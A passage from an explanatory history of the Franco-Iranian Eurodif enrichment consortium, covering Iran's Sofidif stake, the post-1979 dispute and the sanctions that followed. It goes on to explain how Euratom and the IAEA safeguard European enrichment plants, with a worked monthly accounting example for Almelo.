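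The parties to that agreement, dated 9 October 1973, came from five countries. They were the CEA, two Italian bodies, two Belgian ones, the Spanish uranium company ENUSA and Sweden's AB Atomenergi, according to the 2007 reference document of Areva, the state-controlled nuclear group that later owned the French share. They founded Eurodif as a French company to research gaseous diffusion, build and operate plants, and sell enriched uranium. *Nuclear France Abroad* (Schneider 2009) interprets Eurodif as an attempt to break the American enrichment monopoly, which had also worried the Urenco partners.

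War had broken out in the Middle East three days before the signing, and the rise in oil prices that followed made a fuel plant more urgent. The French government approved the project in November. In February 1974 Tricastin was chosen over Tarquinia, a site in Italy. A plant at Tarquinia would have stood in a state without nuclear weapons, and it would have been harder to argue for leaving everything to the host.

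### Iran buys in through Sofidif

According to Schneider, France and Iran signed an agreement on 23 February 1974 that led to a joint holding company, Sofidif, through which Iran took over Sweden's 10% of Eurodif in 1975. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* counts Iran among the five founders and omits Sweden, but the 1973 agreement has a Swedish party and no Iranian one.

Iran also lent the CEA $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant. At the exchange rates of the time, the loan was more than half the 1973 cost estimate of 7.4 billion francs, though Iran was to own only a tenth of Eurodif.

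The CEA owned 60% of Sofidif and the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) owned 40%. Sofidif held 25% of Eurodif. Sweden had given up only 10%, so the CEA presumably contributed the other 15 points from its own holding. Iran therefore held 10% of Eurodif indirectly, through a company that France controlled.

Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes the shares from a 1977 report by two specialists at the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Areva's document gives the shares as they stood thirty years later.

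| Shareholder in Eurodif | 1977 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| France, directly | 28% | 44.65% |
| Sofidif (60% French, 40% Iranian) | 25% | 25% |
| Italy | 25% | 8.13% |
| Belgium | 11% | 11.11% |
| Spain | 11% | 11.11% |

To find each country's indirect stake, multiply its share of Sofidif by Sofidif's share of Eurodif. For 1977 this gives:

Iran: 40% × 25% = 10%

France: 28% + (60% × 25%) = 43%

By this count France had less than half of the capital. Votes work differently, because a holding company votes all its shares as one block. With a majority in Sofidif, France could normally direct the whole 25%:

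French-controlled votes: 28% + 25% = 53%

Sofidif therefore gave France a voting majority that its own investment alone would not have given it. This may be why Areva describes the CEA as Eurodif's majority owner. By 2007 Italy, which had given up nuclear power, had cut its holding by about 17 percentage points, and France's direct holding had grown by almost the same amount. By then France controlled nearly 70% of the votes.

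Iran was to have a larger share in a second plant, which was never built. In 1975 the partners set up another company, Coredif, to study future demand and build the plant if the results justified it. Eurodif owned 51% of Coredif, France 29% and Iran 20%. Iran also owned a tenth of Eurodif, which brought its total interest in Coredif to about 25%.

### Whether Iran had a blocking minority

Sofidif had 25% of Eurodif and the other shareholders had 75%, so Sofidif could block a decision alone only if the decision needed more than three quarters of all the votes. French company law normally requires two thirds to change the statutes of a company of this type. These figures do not support the claim in some accounts that Sofidif's stake gave Iran a blocking minority, meaning enough votes to stop decisions that need more than a simple majority.

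Iran did not decide how Sofidif voted, because the French majority in Sofidif could outvote the Iranian representatives.

A shareholders' agreement could still have given Iran a veto out of proportion to its shares. Areva's reference document describes such rights at several of its other companies. For example, major decisions about the chipmaker STMicroelectronics required both French and Italian approval, and certain decisions at the centrifuge maker ETC required a unanimous vote of the directors present. The entries for Eurodif and Sofidif list no veto. According to them, Sofidif only takes part in meetings of Eurodif's supervisory board, collects dividends and passes them on to its two shareholders.

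The 1991 settlement between France and Iran is secret, so Iran could have had an unpublished veto. This seems unlikely, and any such veto brought Iran no visible benefit during the decade it spent trying to recover money from France.

Iran probably had a blocking minority in Sofidif. It held 40%, more than a third, so under the ordinary two-thirds rule France could not change Sofidif's statutes or dissolve it early without Iran's consent. This protected Iran's place in the holding company but gave it no power over the plant.

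### What the shares brought

Eurodif's partners had an option on the plant's output in proportion to their shares. Iran's tenth of the annual 10.8 million SWU was 1.08 million SWU, enough for about nine large reactors. The 1974 agreement also provided for France to sell Iran five reactors, so Iran's share would have more than covered them.

According to Arms Control Today, the foreign partners took no part in running the plant, and only French law governed its operation. This arrangement has clear non-proliferation advantages. Foreign staff who never work in a plant cannot copy its equipment or divert its uranium, and France already had nuclear weapons, so it did not need to misuse the plant to acquire them.

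Arms Control Today also points out that partners who cannot learn about the technology may find it hard to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in a new process. This mattered for a diffusion plant because centrifuges use much less electricity. Belgium, Spain and Italy shared in the profits from diffusion but had to rely largely on France's view of when to replace it.

#### Did Iran learn anything?

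The Sunday Herald's *Iran has shares in French nuclear facility* claims that Iran was learning more about the latest enrichment technology through its involvement. But a spokesperson for the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium.

There is some basis for suspicion. The 1974 agreement was loosely worded on Iranian access to the enrichment industry, and the ministry based its denial on the 1991 terms. Schneider also found that Sofidif, at its general meeting in June 2006, still described its purpose as taking part in the study, construction and operation of diffusion plants. Iran had seats on Sofidif's board, and in February 2006 the head of the AEOI wrote to replace its representatives.

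A seat on a holding company's board offers little chance to learn how to make a diffusion membrane, and Iran did not build a diffusion plant. Its programme uses centrifuges, and the designs came through A. Q. Khan from Urenco, a consortium Iran had never joined.

#### The dividends

Sofidif made a net profit of €17.7 million in 2005 and paid out €17.6 million, according to Schneider. Iran's 40% share of that payout came to about €7 million. If Sofidif had no other income, Eurodif as a whole must have distributed about €70 million.

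Schneider is too generous in calling this an excellent return on the grounds that each share earned €12.80 and had a value of €15.25. The €15.25 is the face value of a share, because a payout of €17.6 million at €12.80 a share implies 1,375,000 shares, and at €15.25 each these come to €20,968,750, which is exactly the company's registered capital. Face value is a poor guide to what Iran had paid to enter the business or what its stake would have fetched. In his summary, Schneider also writes of tens of millions of euros a year for Iran, which is hard to reconcile with his own figure of €7 million.

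### The dispute after 1979

In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million towards future enrichment services. The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini had little interest in nuclear power at first, and the new government cancelled the agreement with Eurodif and stopped its payments.

Iran then wanted its $1 billion loan back with interest. France argued that Iran owed more than the $180 million it had already paid, because the shah had ordered enrichment services that his successors cancelled.

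Accounts differ on when Iran began asking for uranium again. According to one, Iran renewed its demand as early as 1981, once the plant was running, and France refused. Arms Control Today dates Iran's change of mind to around the 1991 settlement. France looks more at fault if the earlier date is right, because it would then have withheld uranium for most of the decade. If Iran asked only in 1991, its own cancellation was the main cause of the lost deliveries.

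On 17 November 1986, France agreed to a partial repayment of $330 million to Iran. Relations between the two countries had been violent, with bombings in Paris and French hostages in Lebanon. Schneider notes that several murders and attacks were apparently linked to the Eurodif affair. On the day of the agreement, the French group Action Directe killed Georges Besse, Eurodif's first chief executive, who by then headed the carmaker Renault. Some writers have connected his death to the dispute, but the link is unproven, and others doubt that a Marxist-Leninist group would have acted for the Islamic Republic.

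#### The 1991 settlement

In January 1991 the International Chamber of Commerce awarded Iran the equivalent of €143 million, on top of about €500 million that France had already paid. France and Iran signed a final settlement in October. Schneider reports that France is said to have agreed to another $1 billion, though it is unclear whether this includes some of the earlier payments.

Arms Control Today puts the loan and interest at $1.6 billion in total, which roughly fits Schneider's figures if most of the last billion was new money. If the loan had been made all at once at the end of 1974 and repaid all at once at the end of 1991, the return would have been about 2.8% a year. France paid some of it earlier, so the true rate was probably slightly higher, but still poor for a period of high inflation. French firms also received compensation for their losses, partly through an export insurance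 company.

Iran kept its 40% of Sofidif. It also wanted enriched uranium under the old contract, but France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. By then Iran was under Western sanctions.

Some later accounts say that the settlement restored Iran's right to 10% of the output for civil use. The French foreign ministry's 2007 statement contradicts them. The ministry was an interested party, but it also had access to the agreement. Whatever the settlement's terms, Iran had never received "a single gram" of enriched uranium from France, according to an Areva spokeswoman quoted in Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009).

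Iran may also have had unenriched material stuck in France. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2006) reported that, according to Iranian officials, Eurodif held some 50 tonnes of Iran's uranium hexafluoride. About two thirds of that weight, or 34 tonnes, is uranium. If it was natural uranium, it would have met roughly a quarter of one large reactor's yearly needs. With its own enrichment plant, Iran could instead have made around 190 kg of weapons-grade uranium from it, nearly seven of the IAEA's significant quantities.

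### Sanctions reach the dividends

After 1991 Iran was what Reuters calls a sleeping partner, which received income but no uranium. The income stopped after 23 December 2006, when the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1737. The resolution required Iran to suspend enrichment and froze the funds of listed organisations, including the AEOI.

France did this through its controls on foreign payments. A decree of 8 February 2007 required the economy minister's permission for any transfer on behalf of a listed organisation, and the government did not approve Sofidif's dividend. The foreign ministry said on 11 April that a European freeze would follow. The Council of the European Union's *Règlement (CE) No 423/2007 du Conseil* (2007) introduced European measures against Iran eight days later.

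Areva confirmed that Iran did not receive its 2007 dividend and that the sanctions also applied to one of the Iranian directors. Iran's ambassador in Paris acknowledged in February 2008 that the money was blocked. Schneider wrote the following year that it was still in French banks.

The freeze did not require France to expel Iran from Sofidif or to take its shares. Iran still owned a tenth of the French enrichment plant, even though the Security Council had told it to stop enriching uranium at home. François Scheer, a former French ambassador who advised Areva's chief executive, said the problem would be solved when the plant shut down.

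### Two lessons from one dispute

Iran had lent money, bought shares and ordered fuel, but received no fuel. It sees the affair as proof that a country cannot rely on foreign enrichment, and Iranian officials have used the episode to argue that Iran should carry out every step of fuel production itself. Arms Control Today suggests that the episode also made them reluctant to accept a later Russian proposal for a shared plant.

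Neff and Jacoby warned in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (February 1979) that the main threat to fuel already under contract was political change, either in the supplier country or between supplier and buyer. They also argued that countries which saw their supply as insecure had an incentive to build their own fuel plants. They judged medium-term security by whether a buyer could get a contract on acceptable conditions and be reasonably certain that the supplier would fulfil it as written. A share in Eurodif seemed to offer more than an ordinary contract, but it gave Iran no way to enforce delivery.

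Iran's argument is weaker because Iran broke off the arrangement first. A supplier that stops delivering after a customer cancels and stops paying is not obviously unreliable. The missing fuel also didn't shut anything down, because Iran had no working power reactor. The refusal in 1991 is better evidence for Iran's view, because by then the two sides had settled their accounts and Iran was still a shareholder. But one failed arrangement is as much a reason to have several suppliers or a stock of fuel as it is to build centrifuges.

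Advocates of non-proliferation draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. France could cut off a shareholder it no longer trusted without recovering equipment or sending home foreign engineers. The IAEA expert-group report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) called Eurodif's multinational record successful. It said that by enriching uranium in only one country and supplying the partners from there, the consortium limited diversion, the spread of technology, secret parallel programmes and the danger that a host would expel its partners and use the plant for weapons.

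This argument is convincing about the spread of technology but much less so about parallel programmes. Iran remained a shareholder the whole time it was building up centrifuge enrichment at home. Its share neither gave it the means to do so nor held it back, and Eurodif's failure to deliver enriched uranium gave Iran's leaders a public justification for the programme.

The expert group also said that a multilateral arrangement should be judged on how well it assures both non-proliferation and supply, and that it is hard to achieve both fully. France's control of everything that mattered at the Eurodif plant let it withhold uranium from Iran, but it also meant that no partner could be sure of getting its uranium if relations with France broke down. This risk was small for Belgium, Spain and Italy because they were close allies of France. The model works best for partners who have little reason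 to fear the host, and they may also be the ones the host worries about least.

### Closure and Georges Besse II

The diffusion plant stopped producing in May 2012, according to ASNR, the French nuclear regulator. *Tricastin*, by Orano, the company that took over Areva's fuel business, says June. In 2013 the regulator allowed the operator to rinse the pipes with chlorine trifluoride, a toxic gas that removes nearly all the uranium left in the membranes. In 2025 the old cooling towers were being demolished, but ASNR was still following studies on how to take apart the diffusion cascades.

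The operating company, Eurodif Production, ceased to exist on 31 December 2019, according to Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2026), an extract from the French company register. But Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025* still lists Sofidif among its companies at the end of 2025, with the same Franco-Iranian name, the same capital of €20,968,750 and the same 60% French holding. Iran presumably still owns the other 40%, with a face value of about €8.4 million.

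The stake seems to have little other value. Sofidif's only asset in 2007 was its quarter of Eurodif, whose plant is now being demolished. As Scheer predicted, closing the plant ended the awkwardness of Iran profiting from enrichment in France, but Iran remained in the company. France may have seen little point in buying out a partner with no influence, or Iran may have been unwilling to sell.

Iran's 10% share did not carry over to the new plant, Georges Besse II, which began production at the end of 2010 and reached full capacity in 2016. The plant belongs to Société d'Enrichissement du Tricastin (SET), whose only shareholder is SET Holding. Orano owns 95% of SET Holding through its chemistry and enrichment subsidiary. Outside shareholders hold the other 5%, compared with the 40% of Eurodif that foreign partners held together.

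The new plant has more French ownership than the old one, but its technology is less French because its centrifuges come from ETC, which France shares with Urenco. In October 2023, Orano began a project to add four modules at a cost of more than €1.7 billion. The European Investment Bank's *Progress on Orano's uranium enrichment plant expansion project* says the bank is lending €400 million of this, partly to reduce Europe's dependence on Russian enrichment. In 1974, France borrowed from a future shareholder to build the old plant. The largest outside contribution named for the expansion is the public bank's loan, which gives the bank no claim on the uranium.

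## Who reports and who inspects: Euratom and the IAEA

In the European Union, the operator of any civil plant must account for the uranium in it, whoever the owners are. A government or company does not take on this duty by owning part of Urenco or Eurodif. The operator reports to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which applies Euratom safeguards with its own inspectors. The Commission then reports to the IAEA on the plants the agency safeguards. These include every civil enrichment plant in the Netherlands and Germany, but in France only those that the government offers and the agency selects.

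The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). It defines the operator as whoever is legally responsible for setting up or operating an installation. The operator must declare the owner's name, among other facts. Under Article 41, if someone established outside Euratom's territory controls an installation, its local management must fulfil all the obligations.

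The company that operates Urenco's plant at Gronau, Germany, has a single shareholder, which is based in London and has been outside Euratom since Britain left. The managers in Gronau must still send their safeguards reports to the European Commission, just as they would if a German utility owned the plant.

### Euratom's powers over operators

The Euratom Treaty dates from 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its safeguards chapter, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), requires the Commission to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its user has declared. The Commission must also check that users respect any conditions Euratom has accepted in agreements with other countries.

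Euratom checks that nuclear material is used as declared, while the IAEA checks that it is not diverted to nuclear explosives. A firm that declared its uranium as reactor fuel and used it for some other civil purpose would break only Euratom's rule. That rule does not itself prohibit weapons, and Article 84 excludes material that is being specially processed for defence or that a military establishment holds after such processing.

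The chapter imposes duties directly on companies. Anyone who sets up or operates a nuclear plant must declare the plant's basic technical characteristics to the Commission and keep records that let the Commission account for the material. Companies report directly to the Commission, but must tell their national authorities what they have sent. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes safeguards as an exclusive competence of Euratom.

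Having the Commission collect and check a plant's accounts, rather than a national authority, is useful when governments own part of the plant. The Dutch state owns a third of Urenco, so a Dutch authority checking the Almelo accounts would be checking a company its own government partly owns. The Commission has no shares in Urenco, but it is not completely independent of the shareholders, because the Council, where the member governments sit, has to approve its safeguards regulation.

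#### Getting into a plant

The Commission recruits its own inspectors. It must consult a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before later ones. Inspectors have access "at all times" to all places, data and people connected with the material, as far as safeguards require it. The host state's officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies for an order from the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. That is fast for a court, but Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant needs only hours to settle after a change of product. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and ask the President to approve it afterwards. In both cases, the host state's authorities must then get the inspectors into the plant.

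#### Sanctions

Article 83 gives the Commission four sanctions against a company that breaks the rules, in order of severity:

1. a warning;
2. withdrawal of benefits such as financial or technical assistance;
3. up to four months under an outside administrator or board;
4. withdrawal of some or all of its nuclear material.

The Commission and the state with jurisdiction over the company must agree on the administrator. At Almelo the Commission would therefore need the consent of a government that partly owns the operator. The Commission can withdraw material without this consent, and for an enrichment plant that would be the harsher measure because the centrifuges would have nothing to enrich. An appeal suspends any of these sanctions unless the court orders immediate enforcement.

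The Commission can also direct a member state to end an infringement by a deadline. If the state does not comply, the Commission or any other member state concerned can go straight to the Court of Justice. Germany, for example, could use this procedure against the Netherlands over uranium accounts at Almelo. It would not have helped in the Khan affair, because the safeguards chapter covers nuclear material and Khan took designs.

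### The rules since July 2025

The Euratom Treaty leaves the details of reporting to a regulation. The latest one took effect on 6 July 2025, replacing rules from 2005. According to the European Commission (2025), an evaluation completed in 2022 found that the old rules had worked but had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear sector had changed.

An operator planning a new enrichment plant must now contact the Commission long before any uranium arrives. The regulation's main deadlines are as follows.

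| When | What the operator sends to the Commission |
|---|---|
| Once it has defined the main design options | A preliminary declaration, with a copy to the host state |
| No later than its first application for a construction licence | Available information on the owner, operator, location, purpose, type and capacity |
| At least 200 days before the first nuclear material is due | The complete design declaration |
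| At least 20 days before work starts on a change | Notice of significant changes to the plant's purpose, type or layout |
| Within 15 days of the end of each month | A report of all changes in the stock of nuclear material |
| At least 40 days before a stocktaking | The programme for the stocktaking |
| Within 30 days of a stocktaking | The material balance and a list of the stock |

The operator must take a physical inventory every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between inventories. It must send the monthly report even if no material has moved.

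The Commission calls the early declarations safeguards-by-design. They let inspectors ask for a measuring point or a place for a camera while the plant is still being designed. They also mean that an operator building an undeclared enrichment plant has already broken the rules, so nobody needs to prove what it meant to do with the uranium. But inspectors must first learn that the plant exists, and centrifuge plants are hard to find.

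Once it has the design declaration, the Commission adopts a decision addressed to the operator. The decision sets the plant's material balance areas, measuring points, stocktaking procedures and list of essential equipment, and covers cameras and seals. The Commission must consult the operator and the host state closely. It has no duty to consult the owners, so a foreign shareholder that wants a say in these provisions has to go through the operator.

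The accounts do record one kind of foreign interest. Operators must use a code in their records and reports to mark uranium that is subject to conditions in an agreement between Euratom and another country. A supplier country can thus keep a claim over how a plant uses the uranium it supplied without owning any of the plant.

The European Commission's 2023 proposal would have extended the regulation to equipment and other non-nuclear items covered by such agreements, but the final text leaves them out. Inspectors can therefore use the monthly reports to locate uranium, but not centrifuges or drawings.

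The new report formats do not apply until 16 October 2028. Until then operators use the old ones.

### The 1973 agreement with the IAEA

Euratom was already inspecting its members' plants when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards. Western European governments tried to keep Euratom as the only inspector, but according to an IAEA history, the Soviet Union, worried about West Germany's nuclear potential, blocked this.

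The compromise was an agreement that Euratom, the IAEA and seven non-nuclear-weapon states, including West Germany and the Netherlands, signed in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The text is in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1973), usually known as INFCIRC/193. The agreement cleared the way for these states to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 but did not enter into force until 21 February 1977, after the Commission had revised its own safeguards regulations. It now covers the 26 EU countries other than France.

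Under Article 3, Euratom applies its own safeguards and cooperates with the IAEA, which verifies Euratom's findings. The IAEA's verification must include independent measurements and observations, but the agency must also take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is and avoid unnecessary duplication.

A Protocol to the agreement divides the work.

| Task | The Commission | The IAEA |
|---|---|---|
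| Design information | Collects it from operators | Examines it jointly with the Commission |
| Facility attachment for each plant | Proposes the contents and helps draft it | Helps draft it |
| Accounts | Collects operators' reports, checks them and keeps central accounts | Receives stock changes monthly, and material balances after each stocktaking |
| Inspections | Draws up the schedule in cooperation with the IAEA and carries them out | Attends some of them, observing or doing its own checks |
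| Inspection papers | Sends working papers if the IAEA was present, and otherwise a report | Uses them to reach its own conclusions |

On a routine inspection, IAEA inspectors may go only to the strategic points specified in the facility attachment, and may examine the plant's records. The agreement also allows a separate material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, so that inspectors can measure everything that goes in and comes out without seeing the step itself. This protects a centrifuge design but makes it harder to learn what the machines are doing, so the IAEA had to negotiate access to the cascade halls.

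The Protocol also limits how much the IAEA inspects. For each plant, the two bodies agree on an estimate of the inspection effort, which is the IAEA's maximum under normal conditions. The limit assumes that the Commission keeps sending its reports and doing its share of the inspections. When setting the effort, the IAEA can also consider how far operators are "functionally independent" of the authority that checks them. An IAEA account of the agreement singles out this criterion. Governments' shares in Urenco matter less to this criterion than they would under a purely national system.

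A Liaison Committee of Commission and IAEA representatives meets at least once a year to review these arrangements. If the IAEA thinks the conditions for the limit no longer hold, the committee must meet as soon as possible, but it can only make proposals. The IAEA's Board of Governors has more power and can call on Euratom or a state to take urgent action without waiting for the dispute to end. If the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, the Board can report this under the IAEA's statute.

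### From observation to joint teams

Under Article 14 of the Protocol, the IAEA normally worked by observing Euratom's inspectors. It had to do this whenever observation could achieve the purpose of a routine inspection. It could do other checks itself if the two bodies had specified them in advance. Otherwise, it could act on its own during an inspection only if this was essential and urgent and nobody could have foreseen the need.

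Watching Euratom's inspections was an awkward way for the IAEA to reach an independent conclusion. An IAEA inspector who watches a Euratom inspector weigh a cylinder can confirm the reading, but the Euratom inspector still does the checking. The Protocol reduced this problem by having the two bodies agree on how to select random samples. It also obliged the Commission to tell the IAEA beforehand which items it would inspect. Even so, governments outside Europe had reason to ask whether the IAEA was verifying Euratom's findings or merely accompanying its inspectors.

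Observation also saved little labour, because the IAEA still had to send inspectors. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked for the IAEA, report in *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995) that the agency used 450 person-days of inspection a year at one uranium fuel factory under this system. They considered this much more than such a plant needed.

The Council approved a second method, joint teams, in September 1977. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" supplementing the Agreement* (1979) called for joint teams at enrichment plants and at plants that handled significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The draft concerned Britain but was meant to produce the same practical results as in the other states.

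A joint team of Euratom and IAEA inspectors had no leader and divided the work among its members. Any inspector could do a job that needed one person, but a job that needed more people required at least one from each body. The team drew up a common sampling plan and gave both bodies identical copies of all its data. Each body could analyse samples itself and drew its own conclusion. Requests to the operator normally went through the Euratom inspector, with an IAEA inspector present if the IAEA thought it necessary.

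Joint teams gave the IAEA a much more active role, but the 1979 estimates show why they did not end duplication. For a plant reprocessing fast-reactor fuel, the draft allotted 670 days a year to Euratom and 630 to the IAEA. Across its six examples, the IAEA's total was never more than a tenth below Euratom's. None of the examples was an enrichment plant, but they suggest that adding a second inspectorate nearly doubled the work.

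The Commission knew that some of the arrangements were out of date. It noted that nobody had revised the rules for calculating inspection effort since 1971–72. It preferred to write new ones for Britain because reopening the old ones might have upset the "delicate compromises" Euratom and the IAEA had reached after long and difficult talks.

### The New Partnership Approach

In 1991 Euratom and the IAEA reviewed their work together. According to *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* (1997), they concluded that they were duplicating a great deal of work and that the IAEA was using far more inspectors in the EU than its safeguards elsewhere required. They also duplicated laboratory analysis. Thorstensen and Chitumbo report that the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in 1990 and assume that Euratom took at least as many, though about half the combined total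 would have been enough.

On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. It replaced observation and joint teams with common planning and the principle of "one job, one person", under which an inspector from either body could do a task on behalf of both. The two bodies would also share laboratories, research and training, and replace inspectors with equipment where they could.

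Blix told the IAEA's Board in June 1992 that member states would not accept arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". Letting a Euratom inspector work alone differed from delegation largely because of the equipment. At ordinary power reactors, for example, a Euratom inspector could install and remove a sealed camera unit, while a device attached to the unit recorded where this happened. Staff from both bodies then reviewed the pictures together in Luxembourg. The IAEA no longer had to watch the inspector, but it needed to be sure nobody had tampered with the camera.

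The IAEA's inspection effort in these states fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200 by 1995, partly because of the New Partnership Approach and partly because two large plants had shut down. The drop at a single German fuel factory, from 450 person-days a year to 65, is more convincing evidence of the approach's effect. The approach covered two enrichment plants, presumably Almelo and Gronau, but the published savings are from fuel factories.

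#### What has changed since

The 1973 agreement is still the legal basis for IAEA inspections in the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states. An additional protocol has widened it since 30 April 2004, according to the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (2005). Earlier safeguards concentrated on declared nuclear material, while the protocol also helps the IAEA look for undeclared material and activities.

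The Additional Protocol divides the reporting between Euratom and its member states. The European Commission provides most of the extra information about nuclear material. Each state declares relevant research that uses no nuclear material, certain industrial activities and its exports of specified equipment. Both describe the buildings on nuclear sites. This division matters for a consortium like Urenco because a company can develop centrifuges without any uranium to account for. A national government may therefore report on the technology while the Commission reports on the enrichment plant.

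The additional protocol also gives IAEA inspectors access to any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already there for an inspection or to check the design, they need to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. A state can ask for managed access, which protects secrets during the visit, but the arrangements must still let inspectors give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear activity there.

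### Plants in nuclear-weapon states

Urenco's three European plants had the same owners, but while Britain was in Euratom they did not all have the same safeguards. Euratom inspected the civil material at all of them. The IAEA had to safeguard the material at Almelo and Gronau, but it could inspect Capenhurst only under Britain's voluntary offer.

| Plant | Euratom safeguards | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
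| Almelo and Gronau | Yes | Yes, on all material in peaceful use |
| Capenhurst, while Britain was in Euratom | Yes, on civil material | If Britain listed the plant and the IAEA designated it |
| Eurodif at Tricastin | Yes, on civil material | If France offered the material and the IAEA selected it |

Britain signed its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA on 6 September 1976, and the agreement took effect on 14 August 1978. The European Commission's 1979 draft explains how it worked. Britain kept a list of the civil plants it offered for inspection, and the IAEA kept a list of those it had designated. Each drew up its list unilaterally. Britain could also withdraw nuclear material for national security reasons if it notified the IAEA.

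The new agreement suspended other safeguards agreements that already covered material in Britain. The IAEA had to designate enough British plants to keep at least as much material of each type under safeguards as those agreements had covered, so it could not base its choice only on saving money.

France was more guarded. It had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the European Commission prepared its *Draft Council Decision giving guidelines to the Commission for the negotiation* (1977). The draft limited IAEA safeguards to material that the French government agreed to submit. It also required the agreement to have no direct or indirect effect on any other material, including on how Euratom inspected it. France, Euratom and the IAEA concluded their agreement in July 1978, but it did not enter into force until 12 September 1981.

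The European Commission's 2025 regulation still has special rules for France. It does not apply to installations or material assigned to defence. Where an installation handles both civil and military material, the Commission and France agree on procedures, and France can make exceptions for national security. Euratom must still be able to account for the civil material.

#### What this meant for Eurodif

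Eurodif's plant started up in 1979, about two years before the French agreement with the IAEA took effect. After that, the agency could inspect the plant under the agreement only if France offered the material there and the agency chose it. The foreign partners had to rely on Euratom for regular outside checks.

Eurodif's foreign shareholders together held 57% of it in 1977, counting indirect stakes, but the plant still had the safeguards status of a French plant. Italy and Belgium were parties to the 1973 agreement, but they did not control the plant at Tricastin, and neither that agreement nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty bases safeguards on ownership. The IAEA did have a right to safeguard Eurodif's enriched uranium once it reached Belgium, because Belgium was then the host.

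This gap probably did little harm, because France already had nuclear weapons. If Eurodif had built its plant at Tarquinia instead, Italy would have had to accept IAEA safeguards on all of it, even with the same shareholders and French diffusion technology.

### One month at Almelo

A simplified example of one month at Almelo shows how the plant's accounts reach the IAEA. Suppose that in March the plant receives natural uranium, enriches it to 4%, and ships 10,000 kg of the enriched uranium to a fuel factory in Germany. It also ships out all the tails, at 0.2%. This takes about 65,000 SWU, roughly 15% of Almelo's monthly capacity.

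The operator weighs the cylinders, samples their contents and records each batch in grams, with the date and the recipient. The product contains 400 kg of uranium-235 (4% of 10,000 kg), more than five times the IAEA's significant quantity.

The 1973 agreement also uses a unit called the effective kilogram, which counts uranium more heavily the more enriched it is. For uranium at 1% or above, the formula is:

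effective kilograms = weight of uranium in kilograms × enrichment²

For the March product this gives:

10,000 × 0.04² = 16 effective kilograms

The same 400 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90% would count as 360. Below 1% enrichment, the agreement uses fixed factors of 0.0001 for natural uranium and 0.00005 for uranium at or below 0.5%.

| March | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) | Effective kg |
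|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium received, 0.711% | 74,400 | 529 | 7.4 |
| Enriched uranium shipped, 4% | 10,000 | 400 | 16 |
| Tails shipped, 0.2% | 64,400 | 129 | 3.2 |

The first two columns balance because enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium. Effective kilograms, which do not balance, help set the amount of inspection and the threshold for advance notice of a shipment. At 4% enrichment, one effective kilogram is 625 kg of uranium. If the March shipment were going to France or outside the EU instead of to Germany, it would be well over the threshold, and the operator would have to notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing it.

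#### From the operator to Luxembourg and Vienna

The operator must send its March report to the Commission by 15 April. The Commission's safeguards staff in Luxembourg check it and enter the changes in the central accounts. The German fuel factory reports the same shipment as a receipt, so the staff can compare the two weights. If the factory measured 9,990 kg, the 10 kg gap would appear as a shipper/receiver difference, and somebody would have to explain it if it exceeded the measurement errors.

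The Commission then sends the stock changes to the IAEA in Vienna. The 1979 draft for Britain allowed 60 days from the end of the month, and the Commission described this part of the British arrangements as fully comparable with those for the other states. On that timetable, the IAEA might not learn of a cylinder moved on 1 March until 30 May, 90 days later. Reports alone are therefore far too slow to meet the IAEA's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium, so it also needs inspections and equipment at the plant.

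#### The inspections

Inspectors from both bodies compare the reports with the plant's records and check cylinders. At a plant that enriches to no more than 5%, the IAEA normally gives at least a week's notice of a routine inspection, though it can carry out some without notice.

The agreement sets a ceiling on the number of days IAEA inspectors can spend on routine inspections at such a plant each year:

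maximum inspector-days = 100 + 0.4 × E

E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput at normal capacity, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. It is therefore wrong to use the 16 effective kilograms from March. At Almelo's full capacity of 5.1 million SWU, with the same enrichment and tails as in the example, the product and tails leaving in a year come to about 1,500 effective kilograms:

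100 + 0.4 × 1,500 = 700 inspector-days

This is more than half of what the IAEA spent on all of Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states in 1995, so the ceiling is unlikely to constrain inspectors in practice. The lower estimates that the Commission and the IAEA agree on for each plant are the more important limit.

#### The conclusion

The IAEA cannot draw a conclusion about Almelo from March alone. It sends the Commission a statement of the book stock every six months, but it needs the yearly stocktaking to check whether the recorded stock matches the uranium at the plant.

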